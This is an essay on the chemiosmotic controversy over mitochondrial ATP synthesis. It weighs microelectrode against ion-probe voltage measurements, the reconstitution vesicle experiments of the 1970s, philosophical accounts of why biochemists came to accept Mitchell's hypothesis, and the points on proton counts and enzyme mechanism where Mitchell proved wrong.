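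An error of 18 mV matters a good deal for some purposes because, if three protons make each ATP, Mitchell's equation implies that a change of that size alters the balance between ATP and ADP about eightfold. This bears on one of Kell's main complaints. Several groups had found that slowing electron transport cut ATP production while the measured voltage hardly changed, and Kell suspected that the ions were responding to some other change in the membrane. But a drop of 10 or 20 mV might also have been enough to slow the enzyme, and the methods were too imprecise to rule that out. They were much better at distinguishing a large voltage from a small one than at showing how ATP production depends on voltage.

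Some dyes work on the same principle as the synthetic ions. Safranin, for example, is positively charged and glows less when it becomes concentrated inside mitochondria. In *Monoterpenoid Epoxidiol Ameliorates the Pathological Phenotypes of the Rotenone-Induced Parkinson's Disease Model* (2023), the glow faded when rat liver mitochondria received fuel, and the voltage signal dropped after a dose of rotenone, which blocks the electron transport chain. To convert brightness into voltage, experimenters usually add valinomycin and vary the potassium outside, so that they know what the voltage should be. The dye measurement then depends on the assumptions of the potassium method as well as its own.

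Pigments avoid some of these difficulties because nothing has to cross the membrane. Carotenoids, the orange pigments of many photosynthetic organisms, absorb slightly different colours almost as soon as the electric field around them changes. The experimenter has to assume that they respond to the voltage across the whole membrane and not to nearby charges. In photosynthetic bacteria, the carotenoids gave about twice the voltage that the ion methods did, and nobody knew why. Kell concluded that neither method deserved confidence. The twofold disagreement shows that at least one of them was badly off, but it doesn't show that there was no voltage.

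### Electrodes inside mitochondria

Physiologists measure the voltage of a nerve cell by pushing an electrode, a fine glass tube filled with salt solution, through its membrane. Most mitochondria are too small for this, but fruit flies have some unusually large ones. In 1969 J. T. Tupper and Henry Tedeschi got electrodes into them and found that the inside was 10 to 20 mV positive. Mitchell's hypothesis required something like −150 to −200 mV, so the reading had the wrong sign and was about a tenth of the expected size. It also stayed the same whether or not the mitochondria were respiring, and uncouplers did not change it, although these treatments should have affected it most.

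One obvious doubt was whether the electrode tips were in the right place. A tip would miss the voltage across the inner membrane if it had pierced only the outer membrane, or if it sat in one of the pockets between the inner membrane's folds, which are still outside that membrane. Tedeschi's group returned to the problem in 1977 and 1978 using mice fed cuprizone, a chemical that makes liver mitochondria grow to giant size. Maloff, Scordilis and colleagues (1978), in *Membrane Potentials and Resistances of Giant Mitochondria*, again found 10 to 20 mV, positive inside, whatever the mitochondria were doing.

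Maloff and colleagues also checked the position of the tip. When they added valinomycin, the voltage changed with the amount of potassium outside, by about as much as expected if the tip was in a potassium-rich space like the interior. Then they removed the outer membrane and unfolded the inner one, which left no space between membranes and no pockets, and the readings were almost identical. In other experiments they pushed the electrode out through the far side, and the voltage across that side was the same. The readings were stable, and they saw no sign that the membrane was becoming leaky.

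The tests are strong evidence that the electrode tip was in the right compartment, but weaker evidence that a punctured mitochondrion behaves like an intact one.

### The trouble with two megohms

A detailed published answer to these tests is hard to find. Kell, who had good reason to discuss one, mentions only a single conflicting measurement, made in bacteria. But Maloff and colleagues also measured the membrane's electrical resistance at about 2 megohms, which suggests a serious problem.

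A pump can keep up a voltage only if it moves charge out as fast as the charge leaks back. Suppose a giant mitochondrion is a sphere 10 micrometres across. At 1.1 microlitres per milligram, it contains about half a millionth of a milligram of protein. Suppose also that it respires quickly, using 200 nanomoles of oxygen atoms per minute for each milligram, and pumps out ten charges for each atom. The pumps then deliver a current of about 1.5 nanoamps, and by Ohm's law

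1.5 nanoamps × 2 megohms = 3 mV.

Holding 150 mV across the same membrane would take 75 nanoamps, fifty times as much as the pumps could supply. With a resistance of 2 megohms, the electrode would therefore have measured almost no respiratory voltage even if Mitchell was entirely right. The size and the rate of respiration are rough guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this result.

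The puncture probably caused this leak, although the membranes of these mitochondria could have been that leaky already. Ordinary mitochondria let very little potassium through without valinomycin, and the protons they release after a dose of oxygen return slowly. Neither would be true if their membranes were that leaky. A stable reading does not rule out a leak, because a hole that forms as the electrode goes in and then stays the same size also gives a stable reading.

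Tedeschi's group had two possible answers, one of which was the valinomycin test. If the electrode had torn a large hole in the membrane, current through the hole should have swamped the voltage due to potassium, unless the valinomycin let even more current through. Yet the expected voltage appeared. This result is hard to reconcile with a torn membrane, and it is the best evidence in the group's favour.

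The other answer is that the punctured mitochondria still worked. Maloff and colleagues promised detailed evidence of this in a separate paper, and Kell writes that mitochondria can make ATP under conditions in which electrodes measure hardly any voltage. If a mitochondrion made ATP at a normal rate with an electrode in it and only 15 mV across its membrane, a leak would be further evidence against Mitchell's hypothesis, because a leak that large ought to act like a strong uncoupler. So the important measurement was how fast the same mitochondrion made ATP during the recording, measured precisely enough to exclude ATP from other sources. Showing that it could still respire would not be enough, because uncoupled mitochondria respire too.

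### Which measurement to distrust

If instead the electrodes were right and the ion methods wrong, the inside would be 15 mV positive, and potassium at equilibrium under valinomycin would be only about 0.56 times as concentrated inside as outside. The textbook measurement gives a ratio of about 500. Both results could be right only if about 99.9% of the potassium inside were bound to something or held there by a pump. The 18 mV errors that Kell described are far too small to explain the 175 mV difference between the methods.

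For binding to explain the results with synthetic ions too, the ions would have to bind when electrons flowed and detach when an uncoupler was added, and inside-out fragments would have to bind negative ions instead of positive ones. This is less improbable than it sounds, because one unknown change in the working membrane might distort all the ion measurements together. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the number of ions suggests. But such a change would have to reproduce the sign and size of a voltage and its response to uncouplers.

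Kell fairly complained that researchers treated electrodes inconsistently. In some other membrane sacs, so much of the probe ion stuck or was pumped out that the ion method gave a voltage of the opposite sign to the electrode's, and researchers believed the electrode. To dismiss the electrode readings in mitochondria, biochemists needed a reason beyond the disagreement with the ion method to think the electrodes had failed, and the resistance gave them one.

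Kell counts three other laboratories that used electrodes and found less than 50 mV in mitochondria or chloroplasts. The chloroplast results hardly count against Mitchell, because chloroplasts rely mainly on a pH difference, although Kell doubts that this difference is as large as others believe. In 1980 another group put electrodes into the bacterium *E. coli*, which also has a proton-pumping chain and an ATP synthase, and found 100 to 140 mV. Kell objects that the group did not test whether an uncoupler removed this voltage, and that the voltage was still below the roughly 150 mV that experimenters have to impose before any ATP forms. Both points are correct, but the result still shows that electrodes can detect over 100 mV across a membrane of this kind.

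In 1985, Hamamoto and colleagues put an oxygen-consuming protein from *E. coli* into an artificial membrane and recorded only 1 to 2 mV, where they had expected 100 to 200. They also blamed a leak. The membrane's resistance was 10,000 megohms, and they calculated that a resistance a hundred times higher would have given the expected voltage. Kell replied that by the same reasoning an even higher resistance would give 1 to 2 volts, more than the reaction has energy to produce. But the voltage should stop rising in proportion to the resistance anyway, because a pump slows down as the voltage against it grows, so Kell's objection doesn't rule out a leak as the cause of the low reading.

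Biochemists therefore had good reasons to give Tedeschi's result little weight, though few published them, but weaker reasons to treat the question as closed. An experiment on a giant mitochondrion with a much tighter seal around the electrode could have distinguished a leak from a real absence of voltage. Kell suggested similar experiments in 1986, either fusing mitochondria into spheres a millimetre across or using the patch clamp, in which the experimenter presses a glass pipette against a membrane until the two form a tight seal.

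### Measurements since then

The ion methods are still in everyday use. *Collapsin Response Mediator Protein 2 (CRMP2) Modulates Mitochondrial Oxidative Metabolism* (2025) tracked the voltage in mitochondria from mouse brains with a TPP⁺ electrode, much as researchers had done in 1979.

Later work has improved the corrections. In 2012 Akos Gerencser and colleagues estimated −139 mV in the mitochondria of resting rat neurons. They still measured it indirectly, using a fluorescent dye and a model of how the dye spreads between the surroundings, the cell and the mitochondria. The model allowed for the volumes of these compartments and for dye that sticks. The figure is smaller than the 180 mV from isolated mitochondria without ADP, as expected, because mitochondria in a living cell are making ATP and protons are flowing back across the membrane. With a pH difference of one unit, the total proton-motive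 force would be about 200 mV.

The imaging in *Super-Resolution Imaging of Voltages in the Interior of Individual, Vital Mitochondria* (2023) is also indirect, although it shows far more detail. The researchers photographed a charged dye inside single mitochondria and watched its brightness change as they added fuel and then ADP. This let them compare the folds of the inner membrane with the parts that lie against the outer membrane. Silva cites physical models that put the voltage difference between these regions at no more than about 30 mV. The researchers converted brightness to voltage using a 1984 model of how the dye binds to membranes.

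Researchers have used the patch clamp to make electrical recordings from the inner membrane since 1987. In most of these experiments, the researcher sets the voltage and records the current, which shows what channels the membrane contains and how well they conduct, but not what voltage respiration would produce. Kumar, Margulis and Mnatsakanyan (2026), in *Investigation of mitochondrial inner membrane ion conductance by planar lipid bilayer electrophysiology*, similarly record currents from pieces of inner membrane placed in an artificial membrane. *Mitochondrial ATP synthase c-subunit leak channel triggers cell death* (2022) used patch-clamp recordings from mitochondria to study a channel, but calculated the voltage of respiring mitochondria from TPP⁺.

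The recordings do give some idea of how large the leak in Tedeschi's mitochondria was. The inner membrane has a very large channel, called the megachannel, with a resistance of nearly 1,000 megohms when fully open. It would take 400 to 500 of these, all fully open at once, to lower the membrane's resistance to 2 megohms.

Kell (2021), in *A protet-based, protonic charge transfer model of energy coupling*, still cites the microelectrodes as direct evidence that the force is too small. Kell (2024), in *A protet-based model that can account for energy coupling*, puts the minimum for making any ATP at 170 mV and argues that the ion methods are all invalid, because proteins in the membrane always transport the ions that researchers use as probes. But such transport distorts the estimate only if the protein uses energy to push the ion one way or couples its movement to that of another substance.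 A protein that merely lets TPP⁺ through would help it reach the same balance sooner, as valinomycin does for potassium. To account for readings of 180 mV when the true voltage is close to zero, proteins would have to concentrate TPP⁺ about a thousandfold inside mitochondria.

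## The artificial vesicles of 1974 and the change of opinion

Most biochemists accepted Mitchell's hypothesis while the electrodes and the ion methods still gave different voltages. Opinion had largely turned by the time Tedeschi's group published its results with giant mitochondria in 1977 and 1978. Much of the evidence that persuaded biochemists came from reconstitution, in which researchers take a membrane apart and put chosen pieces into vesicles, tiny closed sacs made of phospholipids. The experimenter then knows, at least roughly, which proteins are present and which of them could be making a hidden compound.

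### Rebuilding the membrane from parts

From the early 1960s, Efraim Racker's laboratory damaged pieces of mitochondrial membrane with glass beads, ammonia or sound waves until they stopped making ATP, then tried to repair them with protein extracts. Schatz (1996), in *Efraim Racker*, a memoir of a former colleague, recalls that the effects were small and that the group often could not repeat them, partly because the extracts contaminated one another. By 1966 several of the younger researchers had decided to work on something else.

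The group did better with ATP synthase. The enzyme's knob, F1, is attached to the membrane by a base called Fo. Racker and Yasuo Kagawa put both parts into vesicles and added ATP and radioactive phosphate. Some of the radioactive phosphate ended up in ATP, so the enzyme must have been making ATP as well as splitting it. This happened only in sealed vesicles, and it stopped when the vesicles leaked protons. Slater had noted in 1971 that immature yeast mitochondria carry out the same reaction.

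Racker and Kandrach (1971), in *Reconstitution of the third site of oxidative phosphorylation*, added the end of the respiratory chain. Their vesicles contained cytochrome c, cytochrome oxidase (the protein complex that hands electrons to oxygen), coupling factors and a mixture of water-repelling proteins from beef-heart mitochondria. The vesicles made ATP when a dye supplied the electrons. What was new was assembling a working system from separate parts. Fragments of mitochondrial membrane had been making ATP for years, and Racker's group had used them as its raw material, so this was not the first time anyone had seen the reaction outside intact mitochondria, as Scorzato describes it.

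A defender of the chemical hypothesis had no reason to give it up at this point. The proteins still came from mitochondria, so cytochrome oxidase could have been the A in A~C, and the unknown C could have been somewhere in the mixture.

The next vesicles, described in *Ion transport and respiratory control in vesicles formed from cytochrome oxidase* (Hinkle, Kim and Racker, 1972), were simpler, made from only the oxidase and phospholipids. Added cytochrome c supplied the oxidase with electrons. In the presence of valinomycin, the vesicles released protons and took up potassium as they used oxygen. Adding an uncoupler raised oxygen use three- to fivefold, much as it does in mitochondria that have run out of ADP. The vesicles had no ATP synthase and no coupling factors, which counted against one of the old explanations, that uncouplers speed up electron transport by destroying an energy-rich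 compound on its way to ATP. A proton leak would speed up the oxidase without any such compound.

Researchers later did the same with another complex from the chain. The purified complex moved 1.9 protons for every two electrons, compared with 1.8 in mitochondria under similar conditions, so purification did not seem to have removed a separate pump.

Peter Hinkle had worked with Mitchell in Britain before joining Racker's department at Cornell, and according to Schatz he made it his mission to convert Racker. Schatz thinks the phosphate experiment and the oxidase vesicles finally persuaded Racker, which would mean that his best-known experiment did not.

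### A pump from a salt-loving microbe

Walther Stoeckenius, a biologist in San Francisco, had discovered a purple protein called bacteriorhodopsin in *Halobacterium halobium*, a microbe that lives in very salty water. He and Dieter Oesterhelt found that it pumps protons across the cell membrane when light falls on it. This single protein needs no electron transport chain. In 1974 Racker and Stoeckenius put it into vesicles with ATP synthase from beef heart, added ADP and phosphate, and turned on a light.

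The vesicles took up protons and made ATP. In the dark, the proton level returned to its starting level and no ATP formed, according to a summary in a Macmillan biology textbook. Schatz remembers that neither scientist had thought the experiment likely to work.

They had reason to be pessimistic, because both proteins had to face the right way. The knob of the ATP synthase has to be outside the vesicle, where the ADP is. In that position, the synthase makes ATP when protons flow out through it, so the pump has to send protons in, although in the living microbe it sends them out. Luckily, when researchers insert bacteriorhodopsin into ready-made vesicles without controlling its direction, most of it ends up reversed, as *Overcoming Protein Orientation Mismatch Enables Efficient Nanoscale Light-Driven ATP Production* (2024) explains.

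The ones that don't turn round do harm. If a fraction *f* of equally active pumps point inwards and the rest point outwards, the net pumping is

2*f* − 1

of what it would be if they all agreed. With 75% facing inwards, half the pumping is lost, and with 50% there is none left. Some of the enzyme molecules will also face the wrong way, and home-made membranes tend to leak. Since ATP synthase makes almost nothing below its threshold, losing a modest part of the force can cost most of the ATP.

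Gilbert and Mulkay report only that "small amounts" of ATP formed. Racker and Stoeckenius were testing whether ATP synthase can work without anything from the electron transport chain, and a little ATP is enough to show that it can, provided the ATP did not come from somewhere else. The low yield would be a serious weakness if they had been trying to show that protons can supply a cell's ATP at the normal rate.

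A common contaminant of such preparations, adenylate kinase, makes ATP by moving a phosphate from one ADP to another. It works equally well in the dark, so the dark control rules it out, along with every other reaction that does not need light. That leaves the possibility that light was acting on some impurity. *Light‐Driven ATP Regeneration in Diblock/Grafted Hybrid Vesicles* (2020) used a fuller set of controls in a modern version of the experiment: switching the light on and off repeatedly, keeping some vesicles in the dark, and making others that contained the pump but no ATP synthase. The enzyme came from *E. coli*, so nothing left over from a cow's heart can account for the ATP. By then the design was an ordinary laboratory tool. *The affinity purification and characterization of ATP synthase complexes from mitochondria* (2013), for instance, used it to test newly purified enzyme.

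### Where could the compound be?

The vesicles of 1974 had no electron transport chain to supply the A in Slater's A~C. A defender could drop A and suppose that bacteriorhodopsin used light to make some other energy-rich compound. A protein from a salt-loving microbe would then have to make a compound that an enzyme from a cow could use, which is conceivable, since cows and microbes both use ATP. But the only relevant thing anyone had seen bacteriorhodopsin do was move protons, so it would need a second, undiscovered activity. The ingredients of the compound would also have to be in the vesicles already.

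The mixed vesicles were just as awkward for people who thought the chain passes energy to ATP synthase by direct contact, for example through a strained shape. Two proteins that evolved to fit together might do that, but it is hard to see why a microbe's light-driven pump would fit an enzyme it never comes into contact with in nature.

Defenders of a chemical intermediate could still argue that the beef-heart preparation contained an energy-rich compound, which the proton difference regenerated by driving a pump backwards. The same objection had been available after the acid bath. The absence of respiratory enzymes did not rule out a chemical intermediate, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* reports that it did, and Scorzato agrees. If mitochondria normally made ATP through such a compound, but their ATP synthase could also run on protons, Racker and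 Stoeckenius would still have got ATP.

The earlier vesicles make this escape much less attractive. An interviewee whom Gilbert and Mulkay call Roberts explained that ATP synthase still behaves like a proton pump when separated from the chain, so there is no need for a hidden pump between the two. Slater's 1967 reply had relied on such a pump. The vesicles showed that part of the chain can set up a proton difference by itself, and that ATP synthase can use one by itself. A mitochondrion has both in the same closed membrane, so unless something prevents it, protons should carry energy from one to the other, whether or not a compound also does.

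This argument does not establish how much of the energy passes through the proton gradient. Biochemists could not tell from the vesicles whether a working mitochondrion has enough proton-motive force to make ATP, so they still depended on the ion measurements for that.

### How opinion moved

In 1970 Racker published a review with a "Scoreboard of experimental evidence" that compared the two hypotheses category by category. Allchin (1994), in *The Super Bowl and the Ox-Phos Controversy*, likens it to the half-time statistics in a televised football game. A year later, Slater published a table listing eight difficulties for each hypothesis. Both the scoreboard and the table suggest that the field was still undecided.

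Some opponents still hoped to see ATP made without a closed membrane, which would have refuted Mitchell outright. One scientist told Gilbert and Mulkay about a 1972 meeting where someone was to report this in a bacterial preparation. Ten-minute talks did not usually draw a crowd, but this one filled the room, and the opponents were there "like vultures". The evidence that no membranes remained in the preparation was poor, and the opponents left disappointed.

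Younger scientists carried the hypothesis into the big American laboratories. One interviewee spent a month in one after only a year of doctoral research in Britain. Halfway through a seminar he was giving, he realised that his hosts were behind on the new ideas, and he began telling them where they were wrong. The head of that laboratory, whom the book calls Gowan, was very probably Britton Chance, since another interviewee credits Gowan with the analysis of the electron carriers for which Chance was known. A third remembered that a stream of British postdoctoral researchers eventually wore Gowan down.

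The same interviewee also remembered a change in "Fennell", who must be Slater, since the book credits Fennell with the chemical hypothesis. He said it had been unthinkable that Slater would talk in chemiosmotic terms, and that when Slater began to, it "made a big impression on a lot of people". He gave no year but connected the change with his own stay in the United States, and he was surprised by how fast it went. Crofts attributes the biochemists' acceptance mainly to the vesicles, both those made with parts of the chain and those made with bacteriorhodopsin. He also gives younger researchers some of the credit, because more of them knew physical chemistry.

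Mitchell did not think the argument was over. In a passage from 1976 that Gilbert and Mulkay reprint, he complained that several of the most eminent people in the field still preferred explanations based on unidentified compounds or direct interactions between proteins.

In 1977 Boyer, Chance, Lars Ernster, Mitchell, Racker and Slater published a joint review, *Oxidative Phosphorylation and Photophosphorylation*, in the *Annual Review of Biochemistry*. Slater had proposed the chemical hypothesis and Mitchell its rival. In his Nobel lecture a year later, Mitchell cited the review for two different points. One was that some researchers had kept looking for another kind of link between the chain and ATP. The other was that the field had accepted the general principle of a proton current without committing itself on how the chain and the ATP synthase work. The review is therefore good evidence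 that the leading figures had found common ground, but not that they had stopped disagreeing.

Mitchell alone won the Nobel Prize for Chemistry in 1978. Some interviewees seemed a little surprised, because they thought his theory was still open to doubt. But one said the chemical theory was now as relevant as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things give off. According to Schatz, many biochemists were disappointed that Racker did not share the prize.

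In the lecture, Mitchell recalled Max Planck's remark that new scientific ideas triumph because their opponents eventually die. He pointed out that his own opponents were "still in the prime of their scientific lives". Chance, Slater and Racker had not died or retired. Young researchers may have done much of the persuading, but they did not simply replace the people they disagreed with.

### Histories that conflict

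Gilbert and Mulkay warn readers not to take any such chronology, including their own, as a record of what happened. They made theirs coherent by leaving out the contradictions between interviews. Each scientist mostly described his own part, years later, and tended to choose events that made a good story. A popular version was David and Goliath, in which one man from Britain defeats three rich and arrogant American laboratories. Two interviewees who had worked with the same laboratory director gave accounts so different that they hardly seem to describe the same field. One told the David and Goliath story, while the other treated Mitchell's theory as one of several oversimplified models and gave him no heroic part.

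The written sources conflict too. Schatz insists that relations between the laboratories were civilised by later standards and that outsiders have exaggerated the quarrels, but an interviewee remembered the opposition to Mitchell as sometimes "quite vitriolic" and said people packed the meetings because they expected a fight. Schatz also writes that the 1974 experiment convinced even the most stubborn sceptics, which does not fit Mitchell's complaint two years later. Gilbert and Mulkay place the reconstitution experiments in the late 1960s, although the successful ones came out between 1971 and 1974, and they give two different dates for their own interviews.

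They extend the warning to papers and notebooks, which people also write for a purpose. That is fair, but a document from 1971 can't be influenced by later hindsight. Slater's table shows which objections he was willing to print that year. By contrast, the claim that one experiment convinced everybody rests mostly on memory, and it suits both the people who did the experiment and textbook writers who need a short story.

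### Was 1974 a decisive test?

The philosopher Marcel Weber thinks the evidence settled the dispute and that the 1974 experiment was crucial. In his view, the vesicles showed that Mitchell's mechanism was causally sufficient, meaning it could produce the effect without the disputed compound. Control experiments then ruled out other interpretations of the result. This explains why the oxygen pulses of 1965 left most biochemists unmoved, which a simple count of successful predictions cannot explain. Mitchell and Moyle had observed protons leaving mitochondria with all their components, including the disputed compound if it existed, whereas Racker could leave components out of his vesicles.

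Scorzato objects that Weber wants researchers to check every way the interpretation could go wrong, and that the possibilities are endless. This objection is logically correct but not very damaging. The mistakes that discredited the earlier candidates for the energy-rich compound were ordinary ones, such as unrinsed iodine, and ordinary controls exposed them. A more serious difficulty is that a mechanism can be sufficient without being the one in use, as with the reversed sodium pump of red blood cells.

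Weber also described the experiment as a severe test, an idea he took from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if the hypothesis would very probably have failed it had the hypothesis been false. By this standard, the mixed vesicles were a severe test because they should have made no ATP if ATP synthesis depended on a chemical intermediate. The oxygen pulse was a mild test, since protons could come out under either hypothesis.

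How probable is "very probably"? In a statistical trial one can calculate how often a false hypothesis would pass. Here there is no series of similar cases to count, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so somebody has to judge. The entry suggests that it is simpler to see the experiment as eliminating one of two diagrams:

respiration → proton difference → ATP

proton difference ← respiration → compound → ATP

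The vesicles made ATP from a proton difference, and the second diagram has no arrow that would allow this. But there is a third diagram:

respiration → compound → ATP, with compound ⇄ proton difference

This is Slater's side branch with a reversible pump, and the vesicle result does not rule it out. The vesicles would therefore have made ATP even if Mitchell had been wrong about mitochondria, so the test was less severe than Weber believed. The oxidase vesicles were stronger evidence against the third diagram, because they suggested that respiration produces the proton difference directly. The case for Mitchell's hypothesis was strong because the experiments ruled out alternatives that others had left open, so the 1974 result does not deserve all the credit.

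### The price of keeping the compound

Scorzato's explanation does not need a decisive experiment. Defenders can reconcile any theory with any result by adding another assumption, but each addition makes the theory longer. Scorzato defines a theory's complexity as the length of the shortest text that states all its assumptions. To compare two theories, one adds the assumptions each needs to fit the same facts, then checks which theory is longer.

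In 1961 the chemical hypothesis required one unknown compound and Mitchell's required a whole new mechanism, so there was little reason to prefer his. During the 1960s, defenders of the chemical hypothesis had to add that proton movement was a side effect, that the enzymes needed a membrane for support, and that the compound had escaped detection in repeated searches. After the 1974 vesicle experiment, small additions were no longer enough. Defenders now had to include Mitchell's mechanism to explain how protons make ATP, and they had to explain what stopped it from operating in mitochondria, since otherwise the compound would have no role, so it was simpler to drop the compound.

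This account is attractive because it gives the same explanation for why the dispute lasted so long and why it ended. In 1967 two sensible people could disagree about which list was longer, but by 1975 they hardly could. The account also describes what Slater did in 1971, when he set out the difficulties in two columns.

Scorzato's method is weak in how it measures the theories. Scorzato does not write out either theory or count anything, and labels the assumptions small (S) or medium (M). The result then depends on how one divides them up. For example, Scorzato counts a separate, medium-sized model for chloroplasts against the chemical hypothesis, but a reversible pump would have covered both chloroplasts and mitochondria. The failed searches are just as hard to count, since one good explanation could account for all of them. The final difference between the theories is probably large enough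 to survive such corrections, but in a closer comparison, the way assumptions are counted could decide the result.

### How much starting beliefs matter

In Bayesian terms, each biochemist began with some degree of confidence in Mitchell's hypothesis and raised or lowered it with every result. Some made-up numbers help to explain why reconstitution was worth attempting. Suppose a biochemist thought the mixed vesicles had a 20% chance of making ATP if Mitchell was right, since so much could go wrong, and a 2% chance if he was wrong. Success would then multiply the odds in Mitchell's favour by ten, while failure would reduce them by only about 18%.

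| Confidence in Mitchell beforehand | If the vesicles make ATP | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 53% | 8% |
| 50% | 91% | 45% |

The success was strong evidence for the chemiosmotic hypothesis. A failure would have been only weak evidence against it, because the proteins had to insert themselves into the vesicles the right way round, and nobody expected that to go well.

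The table also illustrates the usual objection to the method, which Scorzato takes from Weber. The three biochemists see the same ATP but finish at 9%, 53% and 91%, so the experiment alone cannot explain why they would come to agree. More evidence can explain it, because after three independent results of this strength, the biochemist who began at 1% would be at 91%, and the one who began at 50% would be above 99%.

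The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a worse problem: the 20% and the 2% are guesses as well. Somebody who believed in a reversible pump might have given the vesicles a 15% chance of working even if Mitchell was wrong. That person's confidence in Mitchell's hypothesis would rise from 10% to only 13%. Because the same pump could also explain the acid bath, they would not count the two results as independent. Bayes's rule shows where two careful people disagree, but not which of them has the better guess. Finding that out required a test of the pump, which the vesicles made from separate parts of the membrane provided.

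### Division of the field, and division of influence

Allchin rejects the idea that either side won. As Scorzato reports the argument, the two hypotheses split into several narrower ones, each of which still applied to its own set of cases. The argument has some merit. Energy-rich compounds do make ATP when cells break down sugar, and the phosphohistidine that Boyer found is a real intermediate in the citric acid cycle. A general explanation of how cells make ATP therefore needs both kinds of answer.

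Scorzato replies by asking who went on using Slater's model after 1974. The question is blunt but it is the right one, because the sugar enzyme was never in dispute. Slater had proposed that the same principle also explained the ATP that depends on the electron transport chain, and none of that ATP was left for his compound to explain. Allchin has also argued that the two sides could not agree on what counted as an anomaly. If so, it is hard to see how Slater could list eight difficulties for each hypothesis in one table, or why people who had argued for a decade ended up agreeing.

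There is plenty to support a social explanation, one based on careers, money and reputation. Established scientists, for example, had staked their careers on the chemical hypothesis. One interviewee described the change of opinion as a change in what it was respectable to say, in which the non-chemiosmotic way of talking became the odd one. Gilbert and Mulkay add that people who said they accepted the hypothesis did not always mean the same thing by it. One scientist, who had earlier worked with the chemical theory, maintained that even Mitchell had chemical intermediates "in a way" and had only removed the ones tied to electron transport.

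Weber objects, as does Scorzato after him, that the social explanation does not show why the field settled on Mitchell. This is slightly unfair to Gilbert and Mulkay, who were studying how scientists talk and did not set out to explain who was right, but the objection is hard to answer. Mitchell had only his small laboratory at Glynn, which published much of his theory in its own booklets. His opponents had large laboratories and commanded attention at meetings. If influence had decided the matter, biochemists would have kept believing in the compound. Influence can more easily explain why they took until the mid-1970s to give it up, and why so many then did so within a few years of each other, once Slater and Chance had made it safe to do so.

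## What was accepted, and what Mitchell had wrong

In his Nobel lecture, Mitchell divided the chemiosmotic theory into two levels. The physiological level concerns what the system does, which is to carry energy from the electron transport chain to ATP synthase by a current of protons through the water on either side of the membrane. The biochemical level concerns how each protein does its part, such as how the chain moves protons across the membrane. Mitchell said that biochemists had accepted the first level but that the second was still open.

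At the second level, Mitchell strongly favoured what he called direct mechanisms, in which the protons, or the hydrogen atoms that carry them, take part in the chemical reaction itself. He said he thought the hypothesis worth promoting only because such mechanisms were feasible, but most of the ones he proposed turned out to be wrong.

### Counting the protons again

In Mitchell's version of the chain, one carrier takes hydrogen atoms to the outside of the membrane and leaves the protons there, and a second carrier brings the electrons back. The two carriers form a loop that moves exactly two protons per pair of electrons. Three loops account for the six protons that he and Moyle had counted per pair of electrons from NADH, enough to make three ATP at two protons each.

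By 1978 several laboratories had counted more protons. Mitchell named three of them in his lecture and said they were no serious threat to a "relatively hard experimental datum". But later work went against him:

| Per pair of electrons from NADH | Mitchell, 1978 | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Protons released by complex I, which takes electrons from NADH | 2 | 4 |
| Protons released by complex III, in the middle of the chain | 4 | 4 |
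| Protons released by cytochrome oxidase, at the end | 0 | 2 |
| Total released | 6 | 10 |
| Protons through the enzyme for each ATP | 2 | 2.67 |
| Extra protons to export each ATP | not included | 1 |
| ATP made | 3 | 2.7 |

Some sources give a lower figure for complex III. Silva's *Chemiosmotic misunderstandings* gives two protons, the number the complex takes up from the inside, although it releases four on the other side. The present values per ATP come from Silverstein's *Oxidative Phosphorylation Does Not Violate the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2024). The extra proton drives the import of phosphate into the mitochondrion and the exchange of finished ATP for new ADP.

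Both of Mitchell's totals were too low, but the errors nearly cancelled. His figures gave an ATP yield of 3 (six divided by two), and the current ones give 2.7 (ten divided by 3.67). Measuring only the yield could not have distinguished six and two from twelve and four, because the ratio is the same. Mitchell said in the lecture that the accepted theory fixed the relative numbers of protons but not the absolute ones.

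Counting the protons used for export helps to distinguish between the possibilities. If each exported ATP takes three protons, two for the enzyme and one for transport, then six protons yield only two ATP. Peter Hinkle later measured about 2.5.

### Does cytochrome oxidase pump protons?

Cytochrome oxidase has no hydrogen carrier, so it could not release protons by Mitchell's loop mechanism. He thought it only passed electrons inwards, where they combined with oxygen and with protons from the inside to make water. This would still help to charge the membrane, but no protons would come out. But in Helsinki, Mårten Wikström (1977) proposed in *Proton pump coupled to cytochrome c oxidase in mitochondria* that the oxidase also pumps protons across the membrane. Moyle and Mitchell replied the next year with *Cytochrome c oxidase is not a proton pump*.

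Vesicles containing the purified oxidase allowed a fairly clean test, because an experimenter can give them reduced cytochrome c, which supplies electrons but no hydrogen. If Mitchell was right, the liquid outside should not become more acidic. In 1979 R. P. Casey, Brian Chappell and A. Azzi ran this test and found that the vesicles ejected protons. Chappell's laboratory had been among the first to take the chemiosmotic hypothesis seriously, so this challenge to Mitchell did not come from his old opponents.

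Crofts remembers a long controversy, with some fairly heated debates, that Wikström eventually won. He says Mitchell conceded graciously once convinced. Crofts thinks Mitchell underestimated what proteins can do. A protein can pump a proton by changing its shape or how tightly it binds the proton as an electron passes, without the electron and proton ever travelling together as a hydrogen atom.

### How the enzyme makes ATP

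Mitchell also proposed a direct mechanism for ATP synthase. In the version he defended in 1978, two protons cross the membrane and form water with the oxygen atom that ADP and phosphate release as they join. This mechanism requires exactly two protons per ATP, because both become part of the water molecule.

Boyer thought the protons acted at a distance from the site where ATP forms, by changing the shape of the protein. In his account, each of the enzyme's three sites in turn picks up ADP and phosphate, closes around them and lets them join into ATP with hardly any input of energy. Energy is needed mainly to open the site again, because it holds the new ATP tightly.

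This claim was surprising because biochemists had assumed that the energy went into making the bond. Part of the evidence came from oxygen atoms. If phosphate repeatedly joins ADP and splits off again while both are still on the enzyme, it can swap its oxygen atoms for oxygen from water. In 1973 Boyer's group reported that much of this swapping continued after they added an uncoupler. So ATP could form on the enzyme with little or no proton-motive force, although it did not come off.

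Mitchell complained that explanations of this kind were black boxes, which a theorist could give any number of protons "to suit the experiments of the day", and that they were very hard to disprove. He preferred a definite mechanism, even a wrong one, because it suggests experiments. His criticism was reasonable given what was known in 1978. But being easier to test did not make his own mechanism more likely to be true, and Boyer's became testable once researchers knew more about the enzyme's structure.

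In 1994 John Walker's group in Cambridge published a detailed structure of F1, the part of the enzyme that contains the three sites. The sites had different shapes and surrounded a lopsided central shaft. If the shaft turned, it would push each site through the three shapes in order, as Boyer had suggested.

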